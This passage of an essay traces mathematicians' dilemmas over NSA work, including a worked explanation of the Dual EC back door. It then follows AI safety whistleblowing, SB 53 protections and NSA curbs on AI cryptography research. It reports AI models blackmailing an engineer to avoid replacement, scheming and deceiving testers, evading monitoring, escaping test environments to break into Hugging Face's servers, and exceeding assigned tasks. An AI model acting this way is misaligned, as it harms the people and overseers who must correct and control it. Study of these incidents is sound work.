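The government charged Snowden with theft and two offenses under the Espionage Act. President Obama said that Snowden could have used official channels and pointed to an order he had signed in 2012 to protect whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email, in which Snowden asked its lawyers whether executive orders could override laws. Snowden said he had also raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors. In September 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that he was not a whistleblower and that most of the documents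 he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

The committee's objection to the number of documents was reasonable, since Snowden could have revealed the telephone program with far fewer. Its argument about channels is weaker, because Obama's order gave contractors much less protection than employees, and a complaint about the telephone program would have gone to officials who already knew of it and thought it lawful. Szilard's petition similarly went to officials who had already decided to use the bomb. In May 2015 a federal appeals court, which could consider the question only because of the leak, ruled that the program went beyond what Congress had authorized.

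### How the Dual EC back door works

For many mathematicians, the worst revelation concerned Dual EC, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption software needs to make keys. Such software usually uses a formula to stretch a little true randomness into a long series of numbers. It keeps a secret number, called the state, and updates it after each output. Anyone who learns the state can use the formula to predict all later outputs, including secret keys.

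Dual EC does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points $(x, y)$ that satisfy an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. A simple rule combines two points to give a third, so a computer can add $s$ copies of a point $Q$ to get $sQ$. This is quick even if $s$ is enormous, but cryptographers had no practical way to work backward from $Q$ and $sQ$ to $s$.

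The standard specifies two points, $P$ and $Q$. If the current state is $s$, the generator calculates

$$\text{output} = x(sQ), \qquad \text{next state} = x(sP)$$

where $x(\ )$ means the first coordinate of a point. It drops the first 16 bits of the output before releasing the rest.

The curves in the standard have a prime number of points, which guarantees that $P$ is some multiple of $Q$:

$$P = eQ$$

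The number $e$ is the back door. Finding it from $P$ and $Q$ is extremely hard, but whoever creates the two points can choose $e$ first and calculate a pair to match.

Suppose that this person sees one output. They try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and use the equation of the curve to find $y$ for each one. About half of the possibilities fail because no such point exists. One of the rest is the true point $sQ$, and multiplying it by $e$ gives

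$$e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP$$

The first coordinate of $sP$ is the generator's next state. A little more output shows which candidate was right.

A small example, in which no bits are dropped from the output, uses the curve $y^2 = x^3 + 2x + 2$ and remainders after division by 17. Suppose $Q$ is (5, 1) and $e$ is 3, so that $P = 3Q = (10, 6)$. If the secret state is 2, the generator outputs 6, because $2Q = (6, 3)$. A spy who knows $e$ and sees the 6 finds from the equation that $y$ is 3 or 14. Tripling (6, 3) gives (16, 13), and tripling (6, 14) gives (16, 4), so either way the next state is 16. The spy can then calculate that $16Q = (10, 11)$, so the next output will be 10.

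Thomas Hales, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out in *The NSA Back Door to NIST* that the back door is the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a secret, which Malcolm Williamson had also found at GCHQ. The spy publishes $eQ$ under the name $P$, the user unwittingly publishes most of $sQ$, and both can then calculate the same secret point. Hales thought that noticing the possibility of a back door took no more creativity than an undergraduate homework problem.

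### Six years of warnings

The standard came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that sets technical standards for the government. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, reconstruct how the generator got into the standard. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on a related standards project, where $Q$ came from. Johnson answered that $Q$ was in essence the public key for some random private key. Generating $Q$ another way would have made it much harder for the designers to know $e$, but Johnson wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood why this mattered.

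Kelsey relied on the NSA for the mathematics. In a draft section on the generator's security, he wrote that he was "really blowing smoke" and asked someone who understood the attacks to check it. According to Kelsey, the Microsoft cryptographer Niels Ferguson reported the back-door problem to the related project in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised against doing so and refused to certify products that did. It adopted the standard in June 2006.

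Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow made the problem public in a short conference talk in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual*, describe tests with points they had generated themselves, in which 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door and did not know whether the designer knew $e$. As simple remedies, they suggested dropping about half of each output instead of 16 bits and generating a random $Q$ each time someone set up the generator.

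NIST kept the generator. It told the security expert Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. This was not very reassuring, because anyone who had them was unlikely to tell NIST.

Dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, even though it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Most cryptographers had assumed the matter was settled because nobody seemed to have a reason to use anything so slow. RSA Security, a company that grew out of the RSA cipher, had made Dual EC the default in its widely used BSAFE library. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to do so. RSA Security denied knowingly weakening its products.

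In 2014 Bernstein and colleagues tested the back door on real software. Because they did not know the NSA's $e$, they replaced the points in several products with their own. Using a small cluster of 16 processors, they broke a secure web connection made with one version of BSAFE in less than three seconds. Another version took about an hour.

NIST acted only after the leaks. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the NSA had written the standard and had privately called getting it accepted internationally "a challenge in finesse". In April 2014 NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* removed Dual EC, and NIST made the removal final in 2015. Experts had understood the mathematical problem since at least 2005, but they learned how far to trust the NSA only from the leak.

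Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows $e$. Richard George, a former technical director there, said in 2014 that the NSA had wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose such a slow method, and did not mind if other people used their own points. His account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA Security or with the order to Johnson not to discuss $Q$. The standard seems to have contained a back door. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, thought it "almost certainly" did, according to Woit's *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*.

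Rivest also thought that the back door was designed to give access only to the NSA. That restriction offered little protection in a later case. Juniper Networks had built Dual EC into its firewalls with its own $Q$. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorized code in the software, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced $Q$ years earlier. The intruder could probably read traffic that Juniper's customers thought was secure.

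### The call to cut ties

Since the early 1990s, the American Mathematical Society (AMS) had organized panels to review proposals for NSA research grants. It also published the agency's job advertisements. In late 2013, Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago wrote a letter to the society's journal, the *Notices*, calling on the AMS to end all such ties. Beilinson had grown up in the Soviet Union. *Severing Ties with the NSA* (Leinster, 2013) quotes his proposal to make the agency "socially unacceptable", as working for the KGB had been for many people in his youth.

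In an article in February 2014, Hales concluded that a design with such a clear mathematical structure, giving the NSA exclusive access, was "no accident". In Britain, the University of Edinburgh mathematician Tom Leinster wrote in *Should Mathematicians Cooperate with GCHQ?* (2014) that nuclear physicists in the 1940s had known they were building a bomb, while mathematicians at GCHQ might have little idea how the agency would use their work. The comparison is fair for the physicists at Los Alamos, but most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were working on a bomb. Leinster suggested that individuals could refuse to work for GCHQ, and that heads of department could refuse to give staff leave to do so.

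Keith Devlin, a Stanford mathematician, spent about five years after September 11 on an unclassified Defense Department project to help analysts find useful information in huge amounts of data. In Harris, Jackson and colleagues' *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations* (2014), a set of articles in the *Notices*, he said that he felt betrayed and would no longer collaborate with American intelligence agencies. He also argued that mass surveillance was unlikely to prevent attacks, because collecting more data on innocent people makes the few terrorists harder to find.

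In a hypothetical country of 300 million people, 300 of them terrorists, a computer program that correctly flagged 99 percent of the terrorists but also flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag 297 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people. About 999 of every 1,000 people on the list would be innocent. Devlin's argument applies less well to searches that start with a known suspect and trace that person's contacts, which was the NSA's stated purpose for collecting telephone records. Devlin himself advised using such tools only for deep investigations of likely terrorists.

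### Wertheimer's reply

The *Notices* had trouble finding anyone to defend the NSA. Its editors suspected that some who declined were under legal restrictions. George wrote a defense in August 2014, and Michael Wertheimer, the agency's research director, followed in February 2015.

Wertheimer called it "regrettable" that the NSA had not dropped its support for Dual EC once researchers discovered the potential for a back door. He said the cost of replacing it in Defense Department equipment had not been a good enough reason to keep supporting it. But he defended the original decision, arguing that the standard had offered other generators, that nobody had been required to use this one, and that the public had been able to study the problem from 2007. He denied that the NSA had a broader plan to undermine encryption on the internet.

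Wertheimer did not say whether the agency knew $e$. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, argued in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* (2015) that this was a simple question of fact and that the *Notices* should not have printed the article without an answer. He wanted the society to demand one and to end its cooperative programs with the NSA if the agency refused. Reyzin (2015) posted a reply with 30 signers, including Hales and Leinster, who accused Wertheimer of misleading readers by leaving out the payment to RSA Security and the suppressed discussion of $Q$. The *Notices* published the reply that June.

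Some readers thought Woit expected too much. One commenter on his post saw no deception in Wertheimer's statement, which could just mean that the NSA should have stopped once the public knew about the problem. That reading is possible, but it makes the apology much narrower, since Wertheimer would then regret only what the agency did after 2007.

### The case for working with the agency

For *Breach of Trust*, Bohannon (2015) interviewed a university mathematician who had taken several breaks from research to work for the NSA. He had felt morally obliged to help if his mathematics could prevent another September 11. Recruiters also promised "incredibly hard and interesting puzzles". The Snowden leaks had unsettled him because he cared about the ethics of the agency's mission.

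George, who had worked at the NSA for 41 years, wrote that his colleagues "would not dream of violating U.S. citizens' rights", though he allowed that any group might contain a few bad apples. Wertheimer described them as people who served quietly and honorably. Leinster (2015), in *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA*, did not doubt that many of them saw themselves this way, but replied that almost everyone needs to think well of their own actions and that he would judge them by what they did.

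People outside the agency defended the work too. Mike Shulman, a mathematician commenting on Leinster's 2013 post, thought that the NSA often overstepped its bounds and needed restraint, but that its mathematicians helped to protect free societies and deserved more respect from the profession. In *Mathematicians Discuss the Snowden Revelations*, Andrew Odlyzko, a cryptography expert at the University of Minnesota, called the deliberate weakening of security standards inexcusable and wanted stricter oversight. But he opposed cutting ties with the agency and did not discourage his students from applying for jobs there. He argued that nearly all the responsible officials had supported what the agency did, and that the country needed people to spy on hostile governments and protect its own networks.

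### Why the society did nothing

David Vogan, the AMS president until early 2015, sided with the critics. He compared the suspected weakening of commercial encryption to falsifying medical research for profit. But he told Bohannon that a meeting with one of the society's governing committees had been "terrible". The other leaders showed little interest in even making a public statement about the NSA's ethics. The society took no action, and seems never to have formally decided to keep its ties with the agency. In June 2015 Leinster complained that it had still not publicly explained why it continued to cooperate.

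Direct funding is a weak explanation. Bohannon reports that the NSA planned to spend $4 million in 2015 on research grants, internships, sabbaticals and conferences, while other federal agencies gave mathematicians more than $400 million a year. The NSA's money mattered more in a few fields, such as number theory and probability. In Britain, a research institute that GCHQ helped fund had agreed to give the London Mathematical Society up to £20,000 a year, about 0.7 percent of the society's income. The society could easily have done without this money, but it was also slow to discuss the subject.

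Jobs and personal connections probably mattered more than grants. People often describe the NSA as the largest employer of mathematicians in the country, or even the world, though outsiders can't check the number. Recruiters visited a few dozen universities every year, and the agency had full-time representatives at 55. It also supported mathematics clubs and summer camps for schoolchildren. In 2002 its head of human resources told Congress that the sooner the agency contacted students, the better its chance of hiring them. More than 500 research papers acknowledged its support in 2013. A professor who wanted the society to cut ties might have had to argue with colleagues who had worked at the agency and students who hoped to.

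There is also good evidence of indifference. Korman and Tong, in *The NSA and the social responsibility of mathematicians*, found that only 33 people from mathematics departments signed an academic declaration against mass surveillance between January 2014 and February 2015. A petition to save the funding of a mathematics institute got over 2,000 signatures in a month. The difference is very large, though the petitions are not strictly comparable, because the second had a specific, achievable goal and people outside mathematics could sign it.

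Agreement with the NSA is a weaker explanation. Many members may have shared Odlyzko's view, but few said so in public, and he was hardly endorsing what the agency had done. The leaders' silence also does not prove that members agreed with them. Korman and Tong note that the society's members once voted by large majorities to reduce the profession's dependence on military funding, and that its officers never carried this out. Vogan, however, thought that this time most ordinary members felt much as the leaders did.

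Indifference therefore seems the best explanation, and the many personal ties to the agency made it easier to do nothing. The proposal would also have achieved little in practice for critics. Woit acknowledged that if the society withdrew, the main effect on the grants would be that the NSA had to choose its own reviewers.

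## Safety researchers inside AI companies, 2024 to 2026

AI companies cannot classify information. Apart from the NSA's requests to them in late 2026, they rely for secrecy on confidentiality agreements, trade secret law and equity in the company, which makes up much of a researcher's pay. Thomas Drake, the NSA executive, faced up to 35 years in prison for keeping documents at home. A researcher who breaks with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is more likely to lose a job and perhaps a great deal of money.

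The companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copied it could run the model and remove its safeguards. Detailed findings on how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would also be useful to people trying to make one. Some internal critics have wanted tighter security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company did too little to protect its weights and methods from spies, especially Chinese ones. But a company can guard its weights and still publish how the model behaved in tests, so the risk of theft is a weak reason for keeping hazards secret.

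### What researchers can publish

Google DeepMind built its reputation on open research, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its publication rules. Researchers needed approval from more people and had to wait six months to publish "strategic" papers on generative AI. Staff told the newspaper that managers had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. Someone close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses. Gregory Breit's committee had also asked physicists to delay publication, but it feared a German bomb, while Google was mainly protecting its commercial position.

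Two former OpenAI employees have complained about limits on publishing risk research. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who left in October 2024, wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published work, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish on the dangers of AI that matches human abilities. He told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment on his claims.

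Anthropic said in a 2023 statement of its views on safety that it generally does not publish research that would make models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It does publish safety research. The rule also keeps useful methods from competitors, so outsiders cannot tell how far caution motivates it.

All three companies publish reports on tests of their models, often called system cards, and some of the results are unflattering. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs, even though the replacement supposedly shared its values. OpenAI reported in its documentation that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is harder to monitor. The Soviet ministry that designed the Chernobyl reactor never told the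 public anything comparable about its products. But the companies choose which tests to run and describe, and readers cannot check what the reports leave out.

AI companies have been slower to disclose accidents. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, complains that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI also kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. OpenAI did bring in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates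 AI models, which in late August published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in.

### Equity and the promise not to criticize

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticizing the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo refused, although he had nearly $2 million at stake. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. The Army had placed Joseph Rotblat under a similar ban when he left Los Alamos, using threats rather than money.

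Within days of the report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back vested equity. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, although Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed it. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

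In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that the companies knew much more than the public about the risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to share that information with governments. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers were not yet illegal. The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024) quotes the signers' claim that employees were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public."

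The letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies for four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and they would tolerate open criticism as long as employees protected trade secrets. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would also not punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies have most reason to resist the last commitment, because each employee would judge whether the other channels had failed. GCHQ objected to Gordon Welchman's memoir for the same reason.

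OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee of board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Altman sat on that committee until September 2024.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing and said he might study poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. His letter was too general to count as dissent or to give managers anything definite to fix.

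Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week and gave a much more precise reason in the *New York Times*. The company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig feared that earning money from them would put it under pressure to exploit what people had confided to the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI had already promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. Hitzig expected it to follow such rules at first, but doubted that it would keep following them given the financial incentives to break them.

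In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators who had disagreed about AI to back the same bill. Within a month he was due to testify to the New York City Council. LampLighter's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also left around the start of October, saying that the company was not showing "the level of care" that AI required.

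All four could explain themselves in public immediately, while Leo Szilard's petition stayed secret for 13 years. They quickly drew attention, but legislation was slow to follow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. People who resign also lose access to the evidence. Coxon could keep repeating his general warning, but he could no longer see the next model's test results.

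### Three firings at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety group.

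The three denied wrongdoing in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on October 8. Korbak had been a contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been negotiating a commitment among several companies to keep their models' written reasoning understandable so that people can monitor it. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported this within minutes.

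OpenAI replied the next day that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that its work required a high degree of trust. It published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both sides may be partly right, since a researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still say more than the company allows. But two days before the firings, OpenAI had signed a White House accord committing it to work with outside evaluators. After the firings, its remaining staff had to guess how much they could safely tell those evaluators.

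In 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another safety researcher, Pavel Izmailov, officially for leaking information. In Aschenbrenner's case the alleged leak was mainly a planning document that he had shared with outside researchers for comments. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, reports his claim that he had earlier received a formal warning for sending his security memo to the board. Aschenbrenner also said that a manager had named the memo as the reason he was being fired instead of warned again. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

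A third case is even harder to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that other employees will notice this.

### How California protects a warning

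A researcher with a safety concern can first raise it inside the company. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which covers its hotline and its promise not to retaliate. Anthropic's safety policy that year provided for anonymous reports of violations of the policy, and barred agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Both companies made these promises themselves and can revise them.

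California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report the results of their assessments before releasing a model, and make no seriously misleading statements about either. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a company that breaks these rules.

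Reporting a danger that breaks no rule is harder, because only a "covered employee" has protection. This means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of weights or a loss of control that injures people. LawAI thinks this covers most safety staff, but the wording is vague and a court may have to settle it. A pre-training researcher like Coxon might well fall outside it. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group who qualify.

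The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evading its developer's control. In New York, by contrast, a serious danger to one person can be enough.

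A covered employee can take such a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The largest companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to company directors. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who honestly reports a suspicion without reasonable cause could lose their anonymity and have no claim if the company retaliates.

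Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, ask a judge to stop it and recover their legal fees. Once they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without it. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000, but that is unlikely to deter a large AI company.

### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors and former employees as well as staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Workers can report to their employer or directly to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has run an encrypted reporting tool since November 2025. The directive also protects people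 who go to the press if the authorities have not acted within three months (six in some cases) or if the public is in imminent danger. None of the American laws or bills described here goes that far. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and European law would be of little use to someone fired in San Francisco.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Employees who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would stop companies from using employment contracts to take these rights away.

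The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it and had moved no further by June 2026. That month he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that could undo existing protection by suspending state AI laws for three years, possibly including parts of SB 53.

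### One test result, followed through the law

Suppose a safety researcher at a large AI company runs 200 tests of a new model's hacking skills. In six of them, the model breaks out of its test environment and copies a password it finds outside. Her managers blame a badly built environment and plan to release the model in two weeks.

She probably counts as a covered employee, so she can use the anonymous channel. But the first required update may take a month and the summary for directors up to three months, by which time customers will be using the model. She can also write to the attorney general straight away, but only if she has reasonable cause to connect six escapes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The tests show that the model can evade control but give little evidence of how much harm would follow.

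A safety researcher has a stronger case if the company has broken its own published rules. If the company releases a model that escaped from tests after its framework said it would not, or denies the escape in its report on the model, she can report a violation of SB 53 without estimating how many deaths the model could cause. Employees have less to report when the company's promises are vague. LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a reported danger that breaks no law.

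| What happens | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| She tells her manager or the attorney general | Yes, if she has reasonable cause |
| She tells a colleague with no power to investigate | No |
| She sends the results to an outside evaluator without permission | No |
| She gives the results to a newspaper | No |
| A contractor who ran the same tests tells the attorney general | Probably not |

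The federal bill would remove the need to count deaths, and the version in the defense bill would cover the contractor. Neither would protect her if she went to the newspaper or the evaluator. Sayidali and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an employee foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law protects that employee.

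### Warnings that changed a release

Some test results have changed what companies released. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic kept training the model, said it had largely fixed the problem in the final version, and published Apollo's advice in the model's system card. It also released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

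The clearest case came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

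However, former employees say GPT-4 went into use in India too early, violating OpenAI's own safety procedures. Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than it may look, because few customers would pay for a model that ignores instructions and uses their apps without permission. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor, a fault customers were much less likely to notice.

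## State control of AI research in 2026: code-breaking work and the idea of a national project

OpenAI presented the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as its own decision. That same fall, AI companies stopped a line of code-breaking research because the NSA had asked them to. The disputes of the 1970s were also about code-breaking, but this time the discoveries came from testing AI models that only a few companies had.

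### From published flaws to secret ones

In July 2026, an AI company could still publish a weakness it had found in a cryptographic method. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a flaw in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without noticing a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. For the smallest test version, the flaw reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the method from NIST's evaluation. Publishing the flaw was an easy choice because HAWK was still only a candidate standard.

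The later findings concerned cryptography already in use. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

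The government asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei was unsure whether every company complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reported that all three did. One of Reuters' two sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had nearly stopped in November. Reuters' account is more specific than VandeHei's and is probably right.

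In October, Birch pointed out that none of the 376 mathematical papers on a list released by OpenAI were about cryptography. Georgy Flerov had inferred the existence of the American bomb project in 1942 from a similar gap in published research. Rumors followed Birch's observation. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*) thinks many of them came from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that the companies were almost certainly sitting on "bombshells".

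### What the warnings left out

On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the owners of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics meant to withstand future quantum computers. Its guidance listed several cryptographic methods to find and remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance did not say anyone had broken these methods, and that none of them are currently approved for classified or military systems.

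Eight large technology companies supported the warning the same day. Matthew Prince, who runs one of them, Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed but could not give all the details (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that there was a discovery and that it was "new" and "valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

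On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to papers on those standards that Anthropic had published on November 30. Both companies would switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

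They did not name the affected algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. The NSA warned that adversaries were already recording encrypted messages to decrypt later. New encryption protects only future messages, so any delay between the discovery and the warning let adversaries collect more messages that used the old encryption. Without the dates, outsiders cannot judge whether the government and the companies waited too long.

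*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects people's guesses about the rest. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though he cautioned that cryptographers use the word in an unusual way.

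Cryptographers call a method broken if an attack beats the best one previously known, even when the attack is still impractical. The usual attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. One that took 2¹⁰⁰ would be about 268 million times faster and a sensational result, but a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. If the real discovery is of this kind, it is a reason to replace the curve over the next few years, not overnight. Soghoian worried that people who could not tell an impractical attack from a practical one would rush the change and cause outages.

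He also understood that the experts who did know had promised to keep quiet, and that anyone who spoke out risked losing access to the most important event of their careers. That threat is milder than prosecution, but it may be enough to silence a cryptographer.

### The rules under discussion

On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions and had shown the companies a draft. People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. The agency would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-assisted code-breaking. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had already begun doing this.

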